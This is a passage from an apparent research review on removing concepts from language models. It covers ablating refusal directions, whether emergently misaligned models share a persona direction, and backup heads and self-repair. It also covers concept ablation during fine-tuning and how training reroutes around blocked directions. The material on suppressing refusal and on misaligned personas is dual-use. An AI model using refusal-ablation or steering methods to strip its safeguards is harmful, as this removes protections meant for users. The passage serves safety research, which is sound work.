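A simple model explains why mixing helps. Suppose each of the eleven directions is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, all these parts are at right angles to one another, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, so ablating one direction removes half of the shared part. The average of all eleven has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared part, so ablating the average removes 92% of the shared part, but less than 1% of the part specific to any one kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with SAEs, in which a small set of latents was active across all the kinds of refusal and many others were active in only one or a few.

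For a spurious concept such as gender, this suggests estimating the direction from pronouns, names and memberships together. That direction should capture what they have in common better than one estimated from pronouns alone. Removing it would still leave whatever is specific to each, and a model could use that too.

Other comparisons also found separate directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals that concern the model itself. The two directions are about 75 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.25), and ablating either one mainly reduces its own kind of refusal. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, but the direction for Bashkir is almost at right angles to it (a cosine of −0.01). That comparison used layer 30, whereas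 the Bashkir signal is strongest at around layers 35 to 40. A direction estimated in English can therefore miss refusal in another language because it points the wrong way or comes from the wrong layer.

### Why right angles do not mean independence

Ablating *v* is guaranteed to change nothing along a direction *w* at right angles to it only at the layer where the ablation happens. Later layers compute new values from the whole activation and can turn a signal along *v* into one along *w*.

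Suppose *v* and *w* are orthogonal directions, and an activation has a component of 2 along *v* and 1 along *w*. The next layer adds half of any positive component along *v* to the component along *w*, which becomes 1 + 1 = 2. If researchers ablate *v* first, the layer adds nothing and the component along *w* stays at 1. Ablating *v* therefore halves the later component along *w*, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

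Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the original difference of averages, and ablating either direction weakened the other's signal in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives another example. A direction for a compliant persona has a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, yet steering towards that persona suppresses refusal. The two directions overlap too little for direct cancellation to explain this.

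Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions *v* and *w* satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, v) = cos(x after ablating w, v) and cos(x, w) = cos(x after ablating v, w)

where *x* is the activation at that layer. Any influence that passes through the nonlinear layers in between would show up as a change in one of these cosines.

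They searched for directions that approximately met this condition with respect to the original direction and all those already found. Several still affected refusal far more than a random direction did, though later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together had a larger effect than ablating the original direction alone. Combining difference-of-averages directions from several layers did not increase the effect in this way.

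The evidence for the researchers' conclusion that distinct mechanisms produce refusal is weaker than it looks, because a single mechanism can produce similar results. In the earlier example, the coordinates x₁ and x₂ do not influence each other, and removing both succeeds on strong inputs where removing one fails, yet the model adds them into a single sum and makes one decision from it. Whether refusal has one mechanism or several, ablating only one of the independent directions leaves the others available to the model.

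### Do misaligned models share a direction?

The same question arises for the persona behind emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning on any bad data pushed a model along the same direction, researchers could find that direction once and reuse it. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets converge on similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

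Nadaf compared three misaligned versions of a Qwen model. After removing the changes that any fine-tuning would cause, he measured the extent to which their activations had shifted in the same direction. The sharing index was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random LoRA changes, and it stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers.

Models can share components as well as directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original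 model.

| Misaligned answers | Medical advice | Financial advice | Sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between misaligned models. Inserting their outputs from one model into another restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect in the second model. These figures come from only nine questions, and the heads do not account for all of the misalignment.

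Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the general claim. They included datasets with other formats and compared the resulting misalignment directions across layers.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
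| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the model fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

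This could happen because ablation sets a component to zero whatever its sign. If the medical model's activations have a component of −2 along the insecure-code direction, on the side away from misalignment, ablation moves them towards misalignment. General disruption could also contribute, and ablating random directions would show how much.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Nadaf trained three models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, and Haseeb and Tahir used the same datasets. Li and colleagues place these three datasets in one cluster because they share an advice-seeking format and lie at similar distances from the test questions in activation space. Insecure code lies much farther away. The sharing index of 0.90 was measured within this cluster, so it is not evidence of sharing outside it.

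Another of Nadaf's experiments supports the same conclusion. He fine-tuned the model on pairs of domains, and financial advice with sports advice shifted it towards misaligned answers more than their separate effects would predict. The two pairs that included code did not show this extra shift. However, the rates of misaligned answers did not follow the same pattern. Training on code and financial advice produced misaligned answers 41% of the time, compared with 27% for all four domains together.

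Nadaf also has evidence that code is not entirely separate from the other domains. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical responses after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations gave a persona subspace for each of four domains, and a shared core captured 89% of the code subspace. The original model may therefore represent a reckless speaker in much the same way across domains, and fine-tuning on code may also change the model along other directions. A direction taken from a fine-tuned model will include some of those changes. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, the cosine dropped to 0.46, which suggests that format is one of them.

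A direction borrowed from a model trained on other data needs testing on the model at hand when it is used for removal. In the Olmo experiment, using a borrowed direction more than tripled the misalignment rate.

### When later components compensate

Removing a component can change what later components do. When the change partly restores the output, researchers call it self-repair. It happens within a single run of the model, without any training.

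Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by replacing one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing else responded, the logit would change by exactly the change in the direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

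self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many attention heads in later layers showed self-repair across a million tokens of ordinary text and several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

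Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides an activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10. If removing it increases the scaling by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

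Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net effect of 0.3*x*. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7*x*, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* and self-repair is 0.7*x*. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

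Neither mechanism means that the model still uses the removed signal. In the last example, the small drop makes the head look unimportant, but the signal changed the output by 0.3*x* before the ablation and does not change it afterwards. The model does continue to use the concept if a backup obtains the same information by another route.

### Backups and counterweights

GPT-2 small has a well-known set of attention heads that appear to act as backups for others. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight other heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Information about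 the correct name still reaches the output.

Tests on the intact model can miss a component that acts as a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, 1 and 0.9. Removing the second signal or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so it looks irrelevant. But if the first signal is removed, the output is 0.9, and removing the second as well reduces it to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when each one is removed alone.

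Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice. For a candidate *u* and a set *S* of main components, the score is

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. In GPT-2 small, this score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score based on the intact model alone reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disruption.

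Conditional co-ablation requires researchers to already know the main components, and Gong and colleagues applied it to attention heads, not directions. Outside the documented backups, it agreed only weakly with directly measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 across four kinds of mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are often counterweights that were active all along. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later direction *r*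 contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A direction with negative γ_r opposes the core and is a counterweight. For example, if own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5, the direction contributes −1 in the unmodified model and +0.5 when the core's signal is gone. A deletion experiment would compare only those two values, so a dormant component might seem to have switched on. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the line, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted contributions at intermediate strengths well.

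Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that their intervention could reach in the name task. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change they checked in the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues used a different intervention from Rushing and Nanda and looked at only one answer position, so the two LayerNorm estimates need not agree.

If their account holds more widely, the compensating parts should be easier to find, because counterweights already have an effect in the intact model. Directions that responded more strongly to the core also tended to have weights that lined up better with the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task and the GPT-2 name task, and they chose directions whose associated words were easy to recognise. In other cases, the compensating parts may really be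 dormant. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed.

The straight line also helps distinguish a released counterweight from another source of the concept. At λ = 0, the core has the same value for both statements in a pair, so if a later direction still helps to distinguish them, the information must have reached it by another route. In the example, the remaining +0.5 would have come by such a route. If own_r were 0, the counterweight would only have stopped opposing a signal that no longer existed.

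### What a coverage test can show

The most direct way to check whether an ablation covers every encoding of a concept is to run the counterfactual test with the ablation in place. If changing the concept alone still reliably changes the output, the model is still using some encoding of it. The test works whether the cause is a missed dimension, a separate kind, an independent direction or a backup, so researchers do not need to count the directions first.

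The value of testing whether removal worked depends on the test inputs. They should express the concept in ways that were not used to estimate the direction. Karvonen and Marks, for example, tested their edit for race on college affiliations as well as names. The inputs should also include strong instances of the concept, since removing a partly correct direction may fail only on those. For emergent misalignment, some questions should resemble the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues found that answers tended to be less misaligned when questions were farther from that data in the original model's activation space, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. A test set of distant questions could therefore miss most of the misalignment.

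A test in which no output changes still puts an upper bound on how often such changes occur. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs changes the output, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the type of pair sampled, so 300 English pairs would not have revealed the separate Bashkir direction.

A failed search for further directions is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target answers throughout their search, which they acknowledge may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also required each new direction to be independent of all earlier ones, so the declining effects of later directions could mean that few directions remained or that the search had become harder. They say they cannot rule out other regions that control refusal. A search on the intact model can also miss a dormant backup, so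 researchers need to repeat it with the known directions ablated. Even a thorough search of a frozen model cannot find directions that training under ablation might create.

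## Ablating a concept during fine-tuning, at generation time and in the weights

Researchers can ablate a concept during fine-tuning, at generation time, or permanently by editing the finished model's weights. Subtracting along the same direction can have very different effects in these three cases.

### Why the timing matters

During training, ablation changes the gradient as well as the activations. With the subspace formula h′ = h − VVᵀh, the gradient of the loss *L* that reaches the earlier layers is

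∂L/∂h = (I − VVᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

The gradient of the loss with respect to *h* has no component in the removed subspace. A weight change that only moves *h* within that subspace leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient descent doesn't make it.

Suppose a model's tendency to write vulnerable code is *y* = *t* + 3*p*, where *t* is the strength of a circuit dedicated to the task and *p* is how far fine-tuning has shifted the model towards a malicious persona. Both start at 0, and the loss is (1 − *y*)²/2. Because of the factor 3, each small step of gradient descent changes *p* three times as much as *t*. Training ends at *t* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, so the persona term contributes 0.9 of the final *y* = 1. The persona affects every topic, so the model also misbehaves in unrelated conversations.

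| | *t* | Persona shift when the model is used | Vulnerable code, *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ablation at generation time only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ablation during training only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablation at generation time removes the persona, but it also removes most of the model's ability to do the task, because the model learned the task mainly through the persona. With ablation during training, *p* receives no gradient, so the model has to learn the task entirely through the dedicated circuit. When researchers then switch the ablation off, *p* is still 0.

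The example assumes that the persona has only one direction and that a dedicated circuit is available. If the persona were the only way to produce the behaviour, ablation during training would leave *y* at 0.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced the training-time version, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. As Nadaf describes it, the method starts with a model that fine-tuning has made misaligned. Researchers compare this model with the original and extract candidate directions, using either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. A person selects the unwanted directions. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again with those directions ablated, and test it without the ablation.

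Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report the results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The task is to write vulnerable code, so a higher score means the model learned more of what the dataset was meant to teach.

| | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Ablation, PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
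| Ablation, SAE directions | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the task score by 54 points. The PCA version, which removed more misalignment, kept 83% of that gain, while the SAE version kept 88%. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. When these are counted, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning is 59.1%, but there is no matching figure for the ablated models.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) add in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the method reduced misalignment about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The human judgement seems to be essential, since Nadaf reports that ablating the leading PCA directions without it also removed misalignment but destroyed the intended task. He also notes that Casademunt and colleagues got the same result as the method by adding 100 benign examples to the training data, so the method is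 most useful where developers can't change the data.

### Finding the persona before any fine-tuning

Having to produce a misaligned model first is a real limitation, because it means the developers already know what goes wrong. Nadaf avoided this by using the persona subspaces mentioned earlier, which he extracted from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in four steps:

1. The model answers a question under neutral instructions.
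2. It reads that answer twice. One instruction describes a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other a writer who gives careful and helpful guidance. A check confirms that the tokens of the answer are identical in both passes.
3. The average activation over the answer in one pass, minus the average in the other, gives a difference vector.
4. Twelve questions and 24 layers give 288 such vectors for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code). The four directions that best capture them form that domain's persona subspace.

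The text is identical, so its content can't be the explanation. But the instructions differ in wording and slightly in length, and a model can encode a description of the writer without acting on it.

The persona subspaces of different domains overlap by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 0.0008. To test whether writing style explains the overlap, Nadaf built style subspaces in the same way, from contrasts such as formal against casual. These overlap each other more (0.80), presumably because a formal register is much the same in medicine as in code. But the core shared by the persona subspaces overlaps the shared style core by only 0.18, so the persona subspace is mostly something other than style.

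The subspace is less clearly separate from the model's ordinary identity. It has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with a direction that other researchers have linked to the default assistant character, so removing the subspace might disrupt the assistant in general.

### Ablating the persona throughout training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice. At every token during training, he ablated up to four persona directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He switched the ablation off before testing, so the results reflect how fine-tuning changed the weights.

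| | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace ablated during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace ablated during training | 27.5% |

Each row covers 2,100 answers from three training runs. The ablated model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 question groups, and its answers were more coherent than those of the ordinary fine-tune. The rate of misaligned answers was also zero when Nadaf fine-tuned on extreme-sports advice instead, and when he first removed the overlap with the assistant direction from the persona subspace. This makes it less likely that general damage to the assistant explains the result.

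The random control removes as many directions as the persona ablation but considerably less of the activation, which weakens the comparison. A random subspace of this size contains less than a thousandth of a typical activation. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. Nadaf did not run one, and he drew only one random subspace.

He also ran the reverse test, adding the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. The dose is a fraction of the typical length of an activation.

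| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, persona direction | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Misaligned answers, random direction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the highest of these doses, 98% of answers were still coherent, and the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

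Drake and Eberstadt obtained a smaller but similar reduction on insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA and ablated a single direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

| Training run | Ordinary fine-tuning | Persona direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75% | 1.62% | 4.38% |
| 2 | 5.12% | 0.75% | 4.50% |
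| 3 | 5.50% | 1.12% | 6.00% |

They also tested why fine-tuning leads the model to use the persona. Before fine-tuning, moving the model's activations towards the persona lowers its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while the slope for a random direction is about 0. The persona is therefore a shortcut in the sense of the example above. But the slope on secure code is −0.37, so much of the benefit may come from something in the direction that helps with code in general.

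When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the model learned to write insecure code but gave misaligned answers only 0.34% of the time, compared with 3.41% for LoRA. The persona's slope in this model was close to zero (−0.004). They conclude that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a dedicated circuit, which makes the persona redundant. With LoRA, misalignment fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, though higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better.

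Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family, and Nadaf's comes from one model. Emergent misalignment varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Ablation might be harder or easier in a family that represents personas differently.

### The narrow behaviour disappeared too

The main objection to Nadaf's result is that the ablated model did not learn the behavior in the dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, 90.2% of the model's answers to financial questions were bad in the same way as the training data, compared with none after fine-tuning with ablation. Nadaf had required in advance that ablation lower this rate by no more than 5 percentage points.

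He argues that the collapse is not an independent finding, because he measured both behaviours with the same alignment score. An answer to an unrelated question counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100, and the threshold for financial questions is 50. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will therefore push both rates to zero, whatever happened to the model's knowledge of finance. A model fine-tuned on harmless data fully retained its task under the same ablation, but this means little for the same reason.

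This is a fair point about the measurement, but it doesn't show that the intervention worked as intended. Ablation may have removed what makes the model broadly misaligned, or it may have left the model unable to take on any bad character, including the reckless financial adviser in the data. Nadaf has a test of whether a model can still write a convincing villain, which could help distinguish these explanations, but he did not run it on this model.

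Another problem is that giving reckless financial advice is an instance of the persona, so there may be no way to teach the task without the persona. Insecure code is a better test, because a judge can assess the code's security separately from the assistant's character. The task scores for concept ablation fine-tuning come from such a test, and they show that most of the narrow skill survived.

Drake and Eberstadt also report that their model kept the skill of writing insecure code, since 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% under random ablation. This is weak evidence, because the measure hardly distinguished a model trained on insecure examples from one trained on secure examples in another of their experiments, where 10.8% of the first model's code was insecure and 9.7% of the second's. A score of 8.0% therefore does not show that the ablated model learned to write insecure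 code.

### Subtracting a fixed amount makes things worse

Steering away from the persona subtracts the same amount from every activation, unlike ablation. When Drake and Eberstadt steered this way while fine-tuning all the model's weights on bad medical advice, misalignment went up. They switched the steering off before testing and averaged the results over three training runs.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
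|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Steering away from the persona | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Steering along a random direction | 15.5 to 19.4% | 12.0% |

(The increase from 24% to 51% that Nadaf cites is the first of the three runs on the smaller model.)

The example from the start of the section shows how this can happen. If steering subtracts 0.5 from the persona shift, the behaviour becomes y = t + 3(p − 0.5). Unlike ablation, steering leaves the gradient on *p* intact, so training makes up for the subtraction and ends at t = 0.25 and p = 0.75. When the steering stops, the model has a persona shift of 0.75 instead of 0.3. Drake and Eberstadt likewise suggest that the optimiser compensates.

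By the same arithmetic, adding the persona during training should help. With 1/3 added to *p*, y is already 1 at the start, so training does not push the model to acquire the persona. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 as preventative steering. Drake and Eberstadt describe it as the mirror image of their result.

Drake and Eberstadt think the effect of removing the persona direction depends on the training data. In their view, a model can learn to write insecure code without the persona, which is only a shortcut, since the examples never signal harm. But the persona is part of what a model learns when it is trained to give openly harmful advice, so removing the direction can backfire. Nadaf instead thinks the outcome depends on whether the direction is ablated or used for steering.

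The evidence favours Nadaf. His own ablation worked on financial and sports advice, both of which Drake and Eberstadt class as openly harmful, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that ablation during training roughly halved misalignment from bad medical advice. However, all of these experiments used LoRA. Nadaf also counts a drop from 21.4% to 9.8% in the fully fine-tuned medical model as a success for ablation during training, but Drake and Eberstadt obtained that drop by ablating at generation time. Neither paper reports ablating the persona during full fine-tuning on medical advice, which would decide the matter.

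### Ablating only at generation time

Once a model has become misaligned, ablation usually removes only part of the misalignment. Nadaf ablated his persona subspace in a published misaligned version of the same 14-billion-parameter model as it generated answers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%), while ablating a random subspace had no effect. Ablating the same persona subspace during training had prevented all of the misalignment. The finished model may also express the persona through other directions, or ablation at three layers may be too weak at this stage, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

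In Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, ablating the persona direction in the most effective group of layers lowered the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a different operation, steering towards honesty, reduced misaligned answers from a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method.

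A further experiment by Drake and Eberstadt shows that a direction that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily one that the model relies on for it. They built a second persona vector by asking the original 32-billion-parameter model to play evil and ethical characters. Adding this vector to that model raised misalignment from 0% to 11.5%, but ablating it from the medical model did not help. Misalignment there was 21.0% before ablation and 27.3% after. Conversely, when they added the direction extracted from a model misaligned by insecure code to the original model, none of its 800 answers was misaligned, even though ablating that kind of direction during training worked.

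Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared ablating the same directions during fine-tuning and at generation time. They took the directions from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tune. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and two datasets, bad medical advice and right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Adherence, scored from 0 to 5, measures how closely the model's medical answers follow the style of the training data. The last column gives the probability of a right-leaning answer to political questions unrelated to finance.

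| | Misaligned answers | Medical adherence | Right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% |
| Ablation at generation time | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time. In both experiments, ablation at generation time removed more of the unwanted behaviour than ablation during training, the reverse of what Nadaf found. This may be because the directions describe how one particular fine-tune changed the model. They fit that model well, but a new fine-tune under ablation won't necessarily make the same changes. Nadaf's subspace came from the original model, where every fine-tune starts.

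The side effects match the worked example more closely. Ablation at generation time roughly halved adherence, and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 general questions, compared with at most 12 for the other methods. The model had learned the medical style partly through the directions that the ablation removed.

### Editing the weights

Ablation at generation time has to run whenever the model does, and anyone with the weights can switch it off. Editing the weights would make the ablation permanent. In each layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks each end with a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Replacing each such matrix *W* with (I − UUᵀ)W stops it from writing to the subspace spanned by the columns of *U*.

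Nadaf tried three edits of this kind. He measured a margin for the edited models, which is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer to the same question. A higher margin means the misaligned answer is more probable relative to the aligned one. He did not sample answers from the edited models.

One edit was meant to remove the original model's misaligned disposition while keeping its ability to portray bad characters. It reduced the margin for portrayal slightly more (by 0.46) than the margin for disposition (by 0.23), but the difference was within statistical noise. Another edit deleted the part of three misaligned models' weight changes that wrote into the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the models.

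For the last edit, Nadaf cleared the persona subspace from the writing matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original model. He then asked whether this had removed the persona or only suppressed it, using a test in three parts:

- *Onset.* He injected the persona direction at increasing doses and recorded the first dose at which the margin had risen by 4 nats, the natural-log unit of the margin. If the persona were gone, bringing it back should take a larger dose.
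- *Slope.* He measured how fast the margin rose with the dose. After a true removal, it should rise more slowly.
- *Re-extraction.* He repeated the original extraction on the edited model, in case the persona had moved to other directions.

| | Onset dose | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, persona direction | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited model, same direction | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited model, re-extracted direction | 0.15 | 76.1 |
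| Edited model, random direction | Not reached | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose as the original and responded about 21% more strongly. About 97% of the re-extracted persona lay inside the subspace that Nadaf had cleared. By all three criteria, the edit had at most suppressed the persona.

Nadaf describes the persona as having re-formed, but no training took place between the edit and the re-extraction. The edit changed six matrices, and the other 45 layers could still write to the subspace. This weight edit has the same weakness as ablating at only a few layers, and the argument for ablation has to rule that weakness out.

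The re-extraction part of the test measures whether the model still writes the persona into its activations. The injection part adds the persona directly, so onset and slope mostly measure whether later layers still respond to it. Editing a few of the matrices that write to the activations was unlikely to change that response.

Nadaf recommends that anyone who claims to have removed a disposition should have to pass such a test. But the original model, which is the test's baseline, responds strongly to injection even though it gave no misaligned answers on the standard questions. A model can therefore behave well and still fail. Failing shows that the persona remains available, which matters if a prompt could bring it back. When Nadaf gave the edited model a prompt that invited bad behaviour, its margin rose, although his main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether the rise crossed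 the threshold. He reports the full test only for the weight edit. The model he fine-tuned under ablation might well fail it too, since he switched the ablation off and the procedure does not delete the persona from the original weights.

Nadaf's negative result covers only one way of choosing what to edit. All three edits rely on the assumption that the weights write the persona along the same directions in which he found it in the activations, but fine-tuning seems to work differently. In one of his runs on bad data, 17% of the change to the writing matrices fell within eight directions shared by the published misaligned models, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. He did not try removing those eight directions from a finished model.

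## How training finds other routes to a blocked concept

The argument for ablation depends on further training not encoding the concept again. It fails when a model reroutes, which means that training restores a blocked behaviour through other directions or layers. Several experiments have found rerouting, including one designed to cause it, but Nadaf's persona ablation remained effective for as long as he tested it.

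### Why blocking one direction strengthens another

In the earlier example of a model learning to write vulnerable code, the malicious persona had only one direction. Suppose it has two, and the tendency to write vulnerable code is

y = t + 3p₁ + 2p₂

where *t* is again the circuit dedicated to the task, and p₁ and p₂ are the shifts towards the persona along the two directions. Everything starts at 0 and the loss is (1 − *y*)²/2, as before. Each small step of gradient descent changes *t*, p₁ and p₂ in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2, so their contributions to *y* are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 4.

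| Ablated during training | *t* | p₁ | p₂ | Share of *y* due to the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 93% |
| First direction | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Both directions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Ablating the first direction nearly triples the shift along the second, because the error that p₁ would have removed remains and keeps increasing p₂.

If the second direction helped much less, with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 2, it would supply only 1% of the behaviour, and ablating the first direction would seem to work. Longer training could change that, for example if the dedicated circuit could supply at most half of *y*. Once the circuit reaches that limit, only p₂ can reduce the remaining error, so training keeps increasing p₂, at about a hundredth of the speed, until the persona supplies the other half. A short run would end before much of this happened.

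Training can find another route to a blocked concept without the model hiding anything. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore call this circumvention instead of obfuscation, since gradient descent gets around a constraint by following routes that still lower the loss.

### Projections and penalties

Researchers can block a direction during training with a projection, which is ablation on every forward pass, or with a penalty, which adds a term to the loss when activations move along the direction. Only the penalty can be outweighed by the training loss. Suppose the persona has one direction and there is no dedicated circuit, so *y* = 3*p*, and the penalty is λ*p*²/2. The total loss is then lowest at

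p = 3 / (9 + λ)

The model ends at *p* = 0.3 and *y* = 0.9 with λ = 1, and at *p* = 0.03 and *y* = 0.09 with λ = 91. A stronger penalty makes the shift smaller but never zero. Under a projection, *p* receives no gradient, however large the training loss.

A penalty also does not change the forward pass, so the model can keep using as much of the concept as the penalty allows. Neither method restricts movement along directions the researchers have not listed.

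### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, then compared the result with the original model using an SAE at layer 20 of 32. Out of about 131,000 latents, they chose 20 in three stages:

1. *Find latents that changed.* They ran both models on 44 test prompts and kept the 250 latents whose average activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most.

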